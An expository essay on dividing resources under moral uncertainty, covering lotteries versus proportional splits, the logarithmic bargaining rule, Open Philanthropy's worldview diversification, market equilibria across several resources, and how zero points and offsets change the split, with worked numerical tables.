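In Trolley the two representatives want opposite things and have nothing to trade, so a lottery decides, with a 10 per cent chance that you push George. Critics can object that what is permissible shouldn't depend on a random draw, and that it is hard to believe a draw could make it permissible to kill George when you are 90 per cent sure that killing him is deeply wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues are divided, with one finding the lottery plausible and another finding it "wildly unattractive".

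They therefore offer a second version without randomising. The representatives bargain as if the draw were going to take place, but the agent takes the option that would have had the highest probability. In Trolley, that means leaving George alone. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that a theory for uncertain agents ought to recommend a definite action, but they leave open which version is better. The second is easier to accept in Trolley, but it is not proportional when the representatives have no deal to make. With two theories at 51 and 49 per cent, the agent would then always take the option favoured by the 51 per cent theory, much as under My Favourite Theory.

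Plant has a different worry about lotteries. Suppose you would like to order meat, and you have 40 per cent credence in a view on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60 per cent in a view on which it is permissible. A 60 per cent chance of ordering meat seems wrong because it ignores how much more is at stake on the first view. Ordering a plate that is 60 per cent meat would be no better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that stakes have no effect in such cases because, with only two options, each theory contains no other difference in value to compare this one with, so credence settles the odds. Plant suggests a bargain over time, in which you eat salad now and later follow the permissive view on something that is more important according to that view. The resource being divided is then influence over a series of decisions.

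### Splitting the pot or drawing lots for it

An agent could draw lots for money even when it can be split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a philanthropic budget to spend on fighting poverty or on animal welfare. He has no relevant doubts about the facts but is very unsure how the two kinds of good compare. If value rises linearly with spending on both of his theories and he measures gains from the worst available outcome, the logarithmic rule recommends a proportional split. Many people in his position feel drawn to a similar split.

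But the rule ranks a weighted lottery for the whole pot as highly as the split. In the running example, giving everything to A with 60 per cent probability, and otherwise everything to B, scores the same as giving A 60 and B 40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a weighted coin.

The lottery and the split tie because the agent works out each option's expected value under each hypothesis before it takes logarithms and weights them by credence. Both options have an expected value of 60 on A and 40 on B, so they score the same. If the agent instead took the logarithm of each possible outcome and then averaged, the lottery would score as badly as any option can, because it is certain to leave one hypothesis with nothing.

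The table gives the scores as geometric expectations, in units of money.

| Option | Expected value on A and B | Logarithm after averaging | Logarithm before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 for certain | 60 and 40 | 51 | 51 |
| 60% chance of 90/10, 40% chance of 15/85 | 60 and 40 | 51 | 34 |
| 60% chance of 100/0, 40% chance of 0/100 | 60 and 40 | 51 | 0 |

Taking the logarithm before averaging over outcomes makes the agent choose against its value hypotheses when it faces ordinary risks. Suppose an agent is certain of A and can have either 40 for A's projects or a coin toss between 10 and 100. The coin toss averages 55, so it is the better option according to A. With the logarithm taken first, the toss is worth only as much as a certain 32 or so, and the agent takes the 40, against the only theory it believes.

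Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness handles James's case better. They think that in such cases either the values are not really linear, or splitting isn't really better than giving everything to one cause. In 2019, this was one of their reasons for tentatively ranking the bargaining approach below at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they conclude more mildly that the bargaining approach is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

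Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider the defence that if a great many people each drew lots for their whole donation, the total would almost certainly be close to a proportional split. They reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, when one should settle the theory first. But a single agent can get much the same effect by drawing lots for each unit separately. With 100 draws, A gets between 50 and 70 units about 97 per cent of the time. The rule still gives this the same score as a single draw for everything.

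The tie seems less damaging given what the hypotheses themselves imply. If value is linear in money, A and B each rank the lottery and the split equally, so a rule that preferred the split would be breaking the tie for the sake of something that has no value on either hypothesis. If value on both grows with the square root of the money instead, the split is worth 7.7 on A and 6.3 on B, against 6 and 4 for the lottery, so both favour the split. If it grows with the square, the split is worth 3,600 and 1,600, against 6,000 and 4,000 for the lottery, so both favour the lottery. People who dislike the lottery may doubt that returns are ever exactly linear, which is one of the explanations that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt offer.

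### Worldview diversification in practice

The best-known real case of dividing money between views about what matters is Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that carries out the giving plans of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described a policy of putting significant resources behind each worldview the organisation found highly plausible. A worldview is broader than a value hypothesis because it combines moral views with beliefs about facts and about how to handle evidence.

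In 2016 money hardly limited the organisation's grants, because it had enough for every grant that met its standards. It considered staff separately. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on each cause, supported by one to three colleagues, and rapidly diminishing returns after that.

Karnofsky also used diminishing returns to argue for spreading money. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of which offers five times as much good as each of the others, and that ten times as much money for any of them achieves only twice as much. If an equal share does 1 unit of good on each of the nine lesser worldviews, spreading the money does 14 units, while giving everything to the best one does 10. This argument compares good across worldviews, which Karnofsky thought might be impossible. Another of his arguments avoids that comparison. People with different values who didn't yet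 know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever became rich should fund everyone's most important causes, up to a point. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a statement by the main funder, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share the winnings.

By January 2018, Open Philanthropy was planning to divide its capital into "buckets", each run according to a different worldview or to practical aims. It expected to give at least 50 per cent of all available capital to buckets focused on the long-term future and about 10 per cent to "straightforward charity", such as charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. It planned to set the division step by step as its giving grew towards a peak that could be ten or more years away. The choice between spending now and saving would be made separately within each bucket.

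Because of that last provision, a single year's grants may not show how the capital is divided. If A has 600 of a total capital of 1,000 and spends 60 a year, while B saves its 400 for later, all of this year's grants go to A even though the capital is split 60/40.

Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy as an apparent example of Proportionality, though they call its rationale "somewhat imprecise". In the 2018 plan, credence was only one of several inputs, and investigations to inform it were still in progress. Open Philanthropy also wanted to consider deals the worldviews might make with each other if they were separate agents, and to give more capital to worldviews with exceptional opportunities by their own standards. For practical reasons, it expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for policy and scientific research. The funders of Good Ventures would make the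 final decision.

*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current description of its approach, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving says it generally divides resources according to how credible or well supported it finds each worldview overall, without comparing them on a single metric. This resembles a proportional split, but Coefficient Giving claims no precise formula. It applies the approach to large sums across cause areas and thinks that smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area. Karnofsky also advised against diversifying for someone giving as much as $100,000 a year. With linear values, the logarithmic rule divides $100 in the same proportions as $1 billion, so advice that depends on budget size must rest on diminishing returns or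 practical benefits.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 and has long tried to equalise the good done by an extra dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas". Doing this across worldviews requires a common scale, though doing it within one worldview does not. The logarithmic rule instead equalises the credence-weighted *percentage* gain from an extra dollar.

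According to the letter, the organisation still faces some zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews, so money is a constraint. Grant-makers' time is also scarce, and they have to divide it between supporting existing grantees and helping to start new organisations. The main constraint can also change within a cause. In early 2025, the team that funds technical research on AI safety concluded that the main obstacle had shifted from a lack of useful lines of research to a lack of funding and talent. Its grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Spending can rise like this without any change in the credence given to a worldview.

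Some commitments cover a single year, such as the further $175 million for GiveWell for 2026 that Jeremy Klemin mentions in the organisation's newsletter. Outsiders can't easily tell how such amounts relate to credences. Emily Oehlsen, replying to a critic as head of the organisation's global health and wellbeing grants, agreed that it had not shared much of its thinking on how it weighs animal welfare against helping people. *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* argues that the organisation's earlier list of worldviews doesn't justify its substantial support for conventional global health charities, given the competition from animal welfare and long-term causes. Even complete accounts would not settle how the amounts relate to credences, because a worldview's share of the money equals its credence under the rule only if money is the limiting resource over the period in question and value rises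 in proportion to spending.

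## Dividing several resources at once

When money and time are both scarce, the agent has to decide how much money and time to give each hypothesis. There is often a division that is better on every hypothesis than dividing both resources in proportion to the agent's credences.

### Money and working life

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a case he calls Double Distribution. Kathleen is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. She has some credence in a theory on which global health matters most and some in a theory on which future generations matter most. On the first theory, the world mainly needs people like her to donate to health charities, while on the second it mainly needs them to research climate change.

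Lloyd gives each theory a representative who owns a share of Kathleen's wealth and a share of her working hours, both equal to her credence in that theory. The representatives can trade, so the health representative sells some hours to the climate representative, who pays for them with money, including the wages from the research. Kathleen ends up spending part of her working life on climate research and the rest on, say, freelance software development, and she gives all her money to global health.

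Suppose Kathleen has 100 units of money and 100 of labour, and her labour earns no wages. Her credence is 0.6 in the health theory (A) and 0.4 in the climate theory (B). With m units of money and h units of labour, A's projects are worth m^0.8 × h^0.2 according to A, and B's are worth m^0.3 × h^0.7 according to B. One per cent more money therefore raises the value of A's projects by about 0.8 per cent, but the value of B's by only about 0.3 per cent.

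The logarithm of each formula is a money term plus a labour term, so Kathleen can divide the two resources separately. As with a single budget, each share is proportional to credence times elasticity. For money, this is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for A and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for B, so A gets 80 per cent of the money. For labour, the figures are 0.12 and 0.28, so A gets 30 per cent of the labour.

| Division | Money for A and B | Labour for A and B | Value on A | Value on B |
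|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each resource split 60/40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Logarithmic rule | 80 and 20 | 30 and 70 | 66 | 48 |

The second division is better on both theories. A has 30 fewer units of labour and 20 more units of money than in the first, so the trade values a unit of labour at two thirds of a unit of money. At that rate, all of Kathleen's resources together are worth about 167 units of money, and A's bundle is worth 100, or 60 per cent of the total. A's share still equals the credence in A, but it is now a share of the total worth rather than of each resource.

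Two real traders might settle on a different price, since a whole range of prices would leave both better off. Lloyd considers the efficient deals that leave neither theory worse off than no deal, and picks the one whose lower ranking between the two theories is as high as possible. He prefers this to the Nash bargaining solution because it also works for theories that don't rank gambles by their expected value. But unlike the logarithmic rule, his method needs a privileged way of measuring each resource, since counting hours and counting the squares of hours would give different answers.

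Lloyd also asks what would happen if climate research offered only full-time careers. The climate representative would then have to buy all of the health representative's hours, and could offer at most all its money plus the wages from a lifetime of research. If the health representative refused, both would put their hours into software development. Kathleen would work full-time as a developer and divide her wealth and income between the two causes according to her credences.

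### Credences as budgets

Kathleen's case is an example of a general result about markets. In a *Fisher market*, buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods in fixed supply. *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* (Cole, Devanur and colleagues, 2016) defines an equilibrium as a set of prices and purchases in which each buyer has the best bundle she can afford and every good with a price above zero sells out.

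Eisenberg and Gale proved in 1959 that, if values are linear, maximising the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' values, weighted by their budgets, gives such an equilibrium. If the buyers are value hypotheses and their budgets are credences, this is the logarithmic rule. Eisenberg extended the result in 1961 to all concave values that scale in proportion to the bundle, so that doubling every resource doubles the value (Garg, Tao and Végh 2024, *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*). Kathleen's two theories meet this condition because the powers in each formula add to 1.

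Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022), in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*, call this a deep result, since the definition of a market equilibrium says nothing about logarithms. But it takes only a few steps to see why each bundle costs exactly its hypothesis's credence:

1. As with a single budget, an extra unit of a resource is worth the same for every hypothesis that receives some. Call this worth the resource's price. It equals pᵢ times the slope of Vᵢ in that resource, divided by Vᵢ.
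2. The cost of the whole bundle is the sum of price times amount over all the resources. This equals pᵢ/Vᵢ times the sum of slope times amount.
3. If value scales one-for-one with the bundle, the sum of slope times amount is Vᵢ itself, so the bundle costs pᵢ.

Peysakhovich and colleagues add that no buyer in such a market envies another, after adjusting for their budgets. Kathleen's credence in A is 1.5 times her credence in B, so A's bundle should be compared with 1.5 times B's bundle, which is 30 units of money and 105 of labour. That is worth only 39 on A, while A's own bundle is worth 66.

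If value doesn't scale one-for-one with the bundle, step 3 fails, and the bundle costs pᵢ times the elasticity of value with respect to the whole bundle. Suppose value on A were the square root of the earlier formula. A would still rank every bundle the same way, and since purchases in a market depend only on that ranking, it would buy the same things. But the logarithmic rule would now give it 67 per cent of the money and 18 per cent of the labour, which together make up 43 per cent of the total worth. The rule's split changes because it also depends on how a hypothesis ranks gambles over bundles, and the square root makes A more cautious about gambles.

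Garg and colleagues show that the results of the two methods can differ only by a limited amount when values are concave. Under the logarithmic rule, each party gets at least half of the value it could have bought with its budget at the prices the rule implies. In the other direction, every market equilibrium reaches at least 69 per cent of the highest possible weighted geometric mean of the parties' values. A market may also have several equilibria in which the same party does very well or very badly, whereas the rule fixes how much value each party gets. *Fisher Markets with Linear Constraints* (2021) shows, with examples of two buyers and two goods, that there may be no equilibrium when there are further limits on what each buyer can hold.

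### Budgets for different years

If this year's money can't be saved for next year, the two years' budgets are separate resources. Suppose an agent has 100 to spend in each of two years. On hypothesis A, a unit of money does the same amount of good in either year. On hypothesis B, it does nine times as much good in year two as in year one, perhaps because a promising project will only be ready then.

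| Method | Year one, A and B | Year two, A and B | Value on A | Value on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year split 60/40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 120 | 400 |
| One joint division | 100 and 0 | 20 and 80 | 120 | 720 |

In the joint division, B gives up its 40 from year one and gets 40 more in year two. Because A values both years alike, this exchange leaves A no better or worse off, and the whole gain goes to B. The starting point for counting gains is a separate choice. If the agent counted them from the year-by-year split instead of from nothing, and maximised their unweighted product, A would share in the gains and receive about 38 per cent of year two.

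Two theories can both gain by dividing resources by period when they care more about different periods. In Lloyd's example Priorities, an agent with equal credence in two theories again has 100 to spend in each of two periods. The first theory's best project is available only in the first period, and the second theory's only in the second. If the theories split each period's resources evenly, each gets a value of 750. If each theory instead gets all the resources in the period with its best project, each gets a value of 1,100.

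The agent's credences may change before a deal of this kind is complete. Suppose that after year one, in which A received everything, the credence in B falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The agent could honour the old deal and give B 80 in year two, or start afresh and give it 20. Lloyd thinks an agent shouldn't be bound by credences it no longer has. He would recalculate the whole sequence of choices, including past ones, as if the present credences had applied all along. Under the logarithmic rule, this gives B 40, which is 20 per cent of the two budgets together. This takes into account that B received nothing in year one, without giving it more influence than the agent now thinks it should have.

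### The problem of small worlds

In the two-year example, the rule gives one answer if the agent decides year by year and another if it decides about both years together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and it is one of their main objections to the bargaining approach.

In their example, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to support homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one, but treats the donation as the much more important choice. Common-sense morality slightly favours giving to the homeless, but treats the killing as the much more important choice.

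| Jenny's choices | Value on utilitarianism | Value on common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin for each choice | 0 | 0 |

If Jenny applies the rule to each choice separately, she tosses a fair coin for each. She then has a one in four chance of both killing someone and funding the cause that is much less important under utilitarianism, a combination worth −9 on both theories. If she applies the rule to the two choices together and measures gains from −10 on each theory, she lets the two die and funds the reduction of extinction risk, a combination worth 9 on both.

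The second answer is clearly better, which might suggest that agents should always consider their choices together. Doing this fully would mean choosing a plan for the rest of one's life that covers every contingency, which nobody can do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that any smaller set of choices is arbitrary, and that a usable theory should give much the same answer for a wide variety of such sets.

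Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the scales are fixed in advance and the theories treat the choices as separable, because the agent can then maximise the total by maximising each part. With equal scales, it gives year one to A and year two to B whether the agent decides on the years separately or together. But the problem returns if the agent has to set the scales itself, for example by making the gap between the best and worst outcomes equal on every hypothesis. Doing this for each year separately removes B's factor of nine and gives A both years, while doing it over the two years together gives B year two. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that versions of expected choiceworthiness that normalise values also have a small-worlds problem.

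They also propose a principle, *decisionism*, for choosing how much to consider at once. It defines an agent's options as the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should compare all four. She should then let the two die and fund the reduction of extinction risk. No human can decide on a complete plan for life, so the principle almost never requires one.

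Decisionism handles Jenny's case well, but it makes the right division depend on how far ahead an agent can plan. A foundation that can commit only one year's budget at a time would give A 60 per cent of year two, while one that can commit two years' budgets would give A 20 per cent, even if the foundations agreed about everything else. That may be tolerable, since advice has to suit the person receiving it. But two people who apply the rule should compare planning horizons before they conclude that they disagree about values.

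Considering more choices together can also make the rule behave more like ordinary expected value. To see this, apply it to uncertainty about facts, with the logarithm taken before averaging over outcomes. An agent bets one dollar on each toss of a fair coin. Every dollar on heads pays 2 if the coin lands heads, and every dollar on tails pays 1 if it lands tails. The winnings add up, and the agent can't reinvest them. Someone maximising expected winnings would put everything on heads. If the agent decides on its stakes for all the tosses in advance, the logarithmic rule puts the following share on heads:

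- 50 per cent for a single toss;
- 64 per cent for two tosses;
- 99.7 per cent for ten tosses.

As the number of tosses grows, it becomes almost certain that about half will be heads, and whenever that happens, betting on heads is better. The logarithm still rules out staking everything, because there is a tiny chance that every toss lands tails, but this chance has a negligible effect on the stakes.

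This averaging, like Kelly's long run of races, doesn't carry over to value hypotheses, so an agent that faced the original choice between A and B every year would still split its money 60/40. But with many small and varied choices, the rule becomes nearly linear in another way, because no single choice changes the total value on A or B by much. The agent can therefore weight A's gains by 0.6 divided by the total on A, weight B's gains by 0.4 divided by the total on B, and maximise the weighted sum in each choice separately.

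In the two-year example, these weights are 0.6/120 = 0.005 for A and 0.4/720 ≈ 0.0006 for B. A unit in year one is therefore worth nine times as much on A's side as on B's. In year two it is worth the same on both, so they share that year. An agent that could roughly estimate its lifetime totals could use such weights as the kind of small-world approximation Greaves and Cotton-Barratt ask for, although the estimates might be poor.

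### Spending that cancels out or serves both sides

So far, each project has had value under only one hypothesis. If some spending has value under both, a proportional split can be wasteful or even pointless.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a case they call Procreation. Jane can fund a fertility programme, which increases births, or a contraception programme, which reduces them. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is wrong. If she divides her savings equally between the two programmes, their effects cancel out. She could also buy bed nets against malaria, which are worthwhile on both theories but not the best use of the money on either.

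If f, c and m are the fractions of her savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that the value is

- 10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism;
- −10f + 10c + 3m on anti-natalism.

An even split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both theories, while spending everything on bed nets is worth 3 on both. The theories' representatives would need a binding agreement to choose bed nets. Knowing each other's plans would not be enough, because the utilitarian does better by funding fertility whatever the anti-natalist does, and the anti-natalist does better by funding contraception whatever the utilitarian does. The product of the two values is (3m)² − (10f − 10c)², which is highest when all the money goes to bed nets.

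This conclusion depends on the credences being fairly close. With credence 0.65 in total utilitarianism, a proportional split would be worth 3 on that theory, as much as the bed nets. At any higher credence, a utilitarian representative who could fall back on the proportional split would reject a deal that put everything into bed nets. The representative would still gain from a mixture of fertility and bed nets, because money that goes to opposing programmes achieves nothing on either theory.

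A compromise can be better than a split even when projects don't work against each other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three options. The first is worth 1 on theory A and 0 on theory B, the second is worth 0 on A and 1 on B, and the third is worth 0.7 on both. With gains counted from zero, the third is best under the rule for any credence in A between 0.3 and 0.7. If these are values per unit of money, an agent with a budget of 100 and credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B should spend it all on the third option. That is worth 70 on each theory, while a proportional split between the other two is worth 60 on A and 40 on B.

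The shared project also maximises expected choiceworthiness here, provided B's scale factor is between about 0.64 and 3.5. Getting the scale right therefore matters less when there is a good compromise.

The market analogy extends to shared projects if each party pays its own price for them. Kroer and Peters (2025) study this arrangement, which economists call a *Lindahl equilibrium*, in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*. The parties' prices for a project add up to its cost, and at those prices they all want the same amount of it. If values are linear and no project has a funding cap, the equilibrium is again the division that maximises the weighted sum of logarithms.

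In the compromise example, A pays 0.6 for each unit of the shared project and B pays 0.4. For each unit of money contributed, A gets 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, compared with 1 from its own project, and B gets 1.75. If the credence in A rises to 0.8, A will pay at most 0.7 per unit of the project, which leaves B to pay 0.3. B's 20 then covers its share of about 67 units. A pays 47 towards these and spends its remaining 33 on its own project, which matches the split under the logarithmic rule.

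The equivalence fails when projects can absorb only a limited amount of money. Suppose each unit of money is always worth 1 on A. On B, the best project is worth 10 per unit but can take only 20 units, and each further unit is worth 1. The logarithmic rule gives 80 units to A and 20 to B, so the value on B is 200. If B had its own budget of 40, 20 units could go to its best project and 20 elsewhere, for a value of 220.

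Kroer and Peters regard this kind of result as unfair. They want a division in which no group of parties could make all its members better off by leaving with its share of the budget. They describe a method that guarantees this even with funding caps, and here it would give A 60 and B 40. One of their main applications is donors pooling their money, where a donor could reasonably object to getting less than her own contribution would have bought.

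The case is less clear for value hypotheses. Moving the last 20 units from B to A lowers value by 9 per cent according to B and raises it by a third according to A. An agent that cares about proportional gains therefore has a reason to move them, though one that treats credences as property rights, as Lloyd does, has a reason not to.

The parties can also reach a better division if one compensates the other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, describes Alice and Bob dividing tokens. In the version discussed in its comments, Alice can exchange each of 100 tokens for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Without payments, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and gives her half of the resulting $1 billion. In general, if both parties value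 some resource linearly and have enough of it, the Nash solution maximizes that value and divides the gain equally.

One commenter objected that an equal split gives no weight to Bob's better exchange rate. The essay's author replied that neither party could get anything without the other's agreement, and that Bob should recover any costs he had paid to obtain his rate.

A side payment between value hypotheses must be something that matters on both. Bed nets could serve in Jane's case, and hours of work do in Kathleen's. Influence over later decisions could also serve, and the essay suggests letting parties trade their weights in a joint decision. It is enough to know, on each theory separately, how many bed nets would make up for a loss to that theory's own projects, without judging that a bed net matters equally on both.

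## Setting the zero point

A hypothesis's gain from a deal depends on the outcome the deal is compared with, called the zero point. For the proportional split in the running example, the zero point is receiving nothing, so a share of 60 is a gain of 60. Under the logarithmic rule, choosing a different zero point can change the split from 60/40 to 48/52, 90/10 or 100/0, even with the same credences and projects.

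### The split with offsets

An *offset* is a positive or negative amount that the agent adds to a hypothesis's share before taking the logarithm. If cᵢ is the offset for hypothesis i, the agent maximises the sum of pᵢ log(xᵢ + cᵢ), and the shares xᵢ still add up to R.

Call xᵢ + cᵢ the hypothesis's holding. The holdings add up to R + C, where C is the sum of all the offsets, and the agent is maximising the credence-weighted sum of their logarithms. This is the original problem with a different total, so each holding equals its credence times R + C. Subtracting the offset gives the share:

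xᵢ = pᵢ(R + C) − cᵢ.

| Situation | Offset for B | R + C | Holdings of A and B | Split of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offsets | 0 | 100 | 60 and 40 | 60/40 |
| B already has 50 from others | 50 | 150 | 90 and 60 | 90/10 |
| B already has 67 from others | 67 | 167 | 100 and 67 | 100/0 |
| B needs 20 before anything counts | −20 | 80 | 48 and 32 | 48/52 |

Handing out the money bit by bit gives the same answers. When B already has 50, the first 75 goes to A, so that the holdings, 75 and 50, are in the same 60/40 ratio as the credences. The remaining 25 is then split 60/40, with 15 going to A and 10 to B. When B needs 20 before anything counts, the first 20 goes to B and the remaining 80 is split 60/40.

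The formula can produce a negative share. If B already has 80, for example, its share is −8. The agent can't take back what other donors gave B, so it gives B nothing and divides the budget among the remaining hypotheses, using only their offsets and rescaling their credences to sum to 1. It may have to do this more than once. Suppose hypotheses with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 already have 0, 65 and 90. The formula gives them 127.5, 11.5 and −39, so the third drops out. The budget of 100 plus the existing 65 makes 165, which a 5 to 3 split would divide into total holdings of about 103 and 62. But the second already has 65, so it drops out too and the first gets all 100.

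Engineers solve the same problem when they divide a transmitter's power among several channels, and they call the method water-filling. Gowers, Hill and colleagues work through an example in *Water Filling in Communications* with three equally weighted channels, offsets of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and one unit of power. The channels get 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, so that offset plus power is 1.333 in each, just as water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor settles at one level. With only half a unit of power, the third channel would get none. For unequal credences, one can picture a separate vessel for each hypothesis, as wide as its credence, with pipes joining them.

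With offsets, the split also depends on the size of the budget.

| Budget | Split if B already has 50 | Split if B needs 20 first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30/0 | 6/24 |
| 100 | 90/10 | 48/52 |
| 1,000 | 630/370 | 588/412 |

In both columns the split approaches 60/40 as the budget grows, because a fixed offset matters less and less.

### What an offset can stand for

A positive offset usually represents other people's spending. An agent that wants total spending on A and B to match its credences should count what others give. Other donors may object, because each unit they give to B makes the agent move 0.6 of a unit from B to A. A donor who gives B 50 therefore raises B's total only from 40 to 60.

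Hypothesis B does not require an agent to count other people's money. If value is linear, the next unit does as much good on B whether B's projects already have 50 units or none. An agent that counts this money is choosing what its logarithms should compare, and it should not describe that choice as diminishing returns.

Economists know negative offsets from the Stone–Geary utility function, which goes back to papers by Geary in 1950 and Stone in 1954. *Stone–Geary meets CES* (Sancho, 2024) describes a consumer who needs a minimum amount zⱼ of each good. Utility is the product of the amounts above these minimums, each raised to a fixed power, and the powers sum to 1. The consumer first buys the minimum of everything and then spends a fixed proportion of the remaining income on each good. This is the logarithmic rule with the minimums as negative offsets and credences as the powers. In the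 running example, B gets its minimum of 20 plus 40 per cent of the remaining 80, or 52.

Sancho estimates that minimum needs accounted for about two thirds of Spanish households' spending on food in 2017 but less than a quarter of their spending on hotels and restaurants. People with higher incomes therefore spend a smaller share on food. Similarly, B's share of the budget in the last column falls from 80 per cent to 41 per cent as the budget grows. Prices can also affect the split again. If B needs 20 hours of work rather than 20 units of money, and the price of an hour rises from 1 to 2, the split changes from 48/52 to 36/64.

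The best option depends on what happens below the minimum. If the 20 is a fixed cost, such as rent for a laboratory, B's value is zero until the agent has paid it, and a lottery can then be better than the 48/52 split. Giving everything to A with 60 per cent probability, and otherwise everything to B, has an expected value of 60 on A and 32 on B, whereas the split is worth 48 and 32. The lottery does better because the agent pays the rent only if B wins. But if falling short does harm on hypothesis B, and larger shortfalls do more harm, the lottery is worth only 20 on B and the 48/52 split is again the best option.

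Costs that belong to no particular hypothesis need no offset, because the agent can subtract them from R. In Lloyd's example, Kathleen divides her money and working life between two theories, and her wealth is what remains after she sets aside her living costs for the rest of her life. For most young people this figure is negative. Each theory's representative then starts with a share of the debt and must pay it off, by working or trading, before donating anything. If Kathleen is 50 short and has credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the debts are 30 and 20. The logarithmic rule treats B's private minimum in much the same way, though this is less obviously fair. A gets 48 rather than 60, and so bears 12 of the cost, whether the 20 pays for the agent's rent or B's laboratory.

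Cash that a gambler keeps back is also an offset. Suppose the track takes a cut, so Kelly's gambler keeps a fraction b of his capital and stakes a fraction aᵢ on horse i at odds oᵢ. If that horse wins, his capital is multiplied by b + oᵢaᵢ, which equals oᵢ(aᵢ + b/oᵢ), so the offset is b/oᵢ. The best stake is pᵢ − b/oᵢ, or nothing if that is negative. Suppose he has 100, the first horse has a 60 per cent chance at odds of 2, and the second has a 40 per cent chance at odds of 1.6. He should keep 80 and bet 20 on the first horse. If the odds on the first horse fall to 1.8, he should bet only 10 on it.

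The odds matter because they change the value of a stake but not the value of the cash. Value hypotheses can have the same problem. If the agent uses log(sx + d), where d is a fixed number in units of value, the offset in money is d/s, so the scale factor s affects the split. (The 1 in log(1 + x) has the same effect when someone changes the units of x.) The scale cancels only if the zero point moves with it. This happens automatically if the agent defines the zero point as an outcome, such as B's projects getting no money, and uses each hypothesis's own value for that outcome.

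### A small donor beside large existing funds

Suppose other people already spend 50,000 on A's projects and 50,000 on B's, and the agent counts all of it. The formula then gives A 10,060, far more than the agent has, so A gets the whole 100.

The logarithm is almost a straight line over the small range that the agent's 100 units can cover. An extra unit for A is worth 0.6/50,000 before the agent gives anything and 0.6/50,100 after it has given all 100 units to A. The agent therefore acts almost as if it were maximising a linear sum, giving all its money to the hypothesis with the highest ratio of credence to existing spending. If others spend 60,000 on A, the agent splits its money only when they spend between 39,900 and about 40,067 on B. It gives everything to B if they spend less than that on B, and everything to A if they spend more.

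This resembles maximising expected choiceworthiness, except that existing spending replaces the scale factor. With 90,000 already spent on A and 50,000 on B, all the new money goes to B, although B has the lower credence and nobody has compared the value of A's goods with B's.

On this reading, Karnofsky's advice that donors giving as much as $100,000 a year should not diversify fits the logarithmic rule even if returns are linear. A donor who counts only her own money would still split it 60/40. She can have the same credences and support the same charities as a donor who follows Karnofsky's advice, and differ only in where she sets the zero point.

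### Where the literature puts the zero point

In ordinary bargaining the zero point is the disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail. Moral theories hold no talks, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. They treat the zero point as something to choose by its results. The literature contains four main candidates:

- **The worst available outcome.** The agent counts each theory's gains from the option that is worst on that theory. This may be a different option for each theory.
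- **The random dictator.** A lottery decides which theory gets its favourite option, with chances equal to the credences.
- **Doing nothing.** More generally, the agent can fix the zero point without looking at how the theories rank the options. Another example is the option that is best on non-moral grounds.
- **The proportional split.** Kaczmarek and colleagues count gains from the outcome in which each theory's representative spends a share equal to its credence.

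Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the first two candidates are closely related when the choice is between two options. If gains are measured from the worst outcome on each theory, the best lottery is the random dictator itself (Proposition 1). This result is behind the weighted lotteries in the earlier examples. Proposition 3 covers every other zero point. The line through the two options meets the zero point's value on each theory at one point, and these two points are the ends of a segment. The solution is the available option nearest to the point that divides this segment in proportion to the credences.

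The offset formula can be drawn as a line showing how much A receives, from 0 to 100. If B already has 50, the line extends to 150, and the point 60 per cent of the way along is at 90. If B already has 80, the line extends to 180 and the point moves to 108. Only 100 is available, so A receives all of it.

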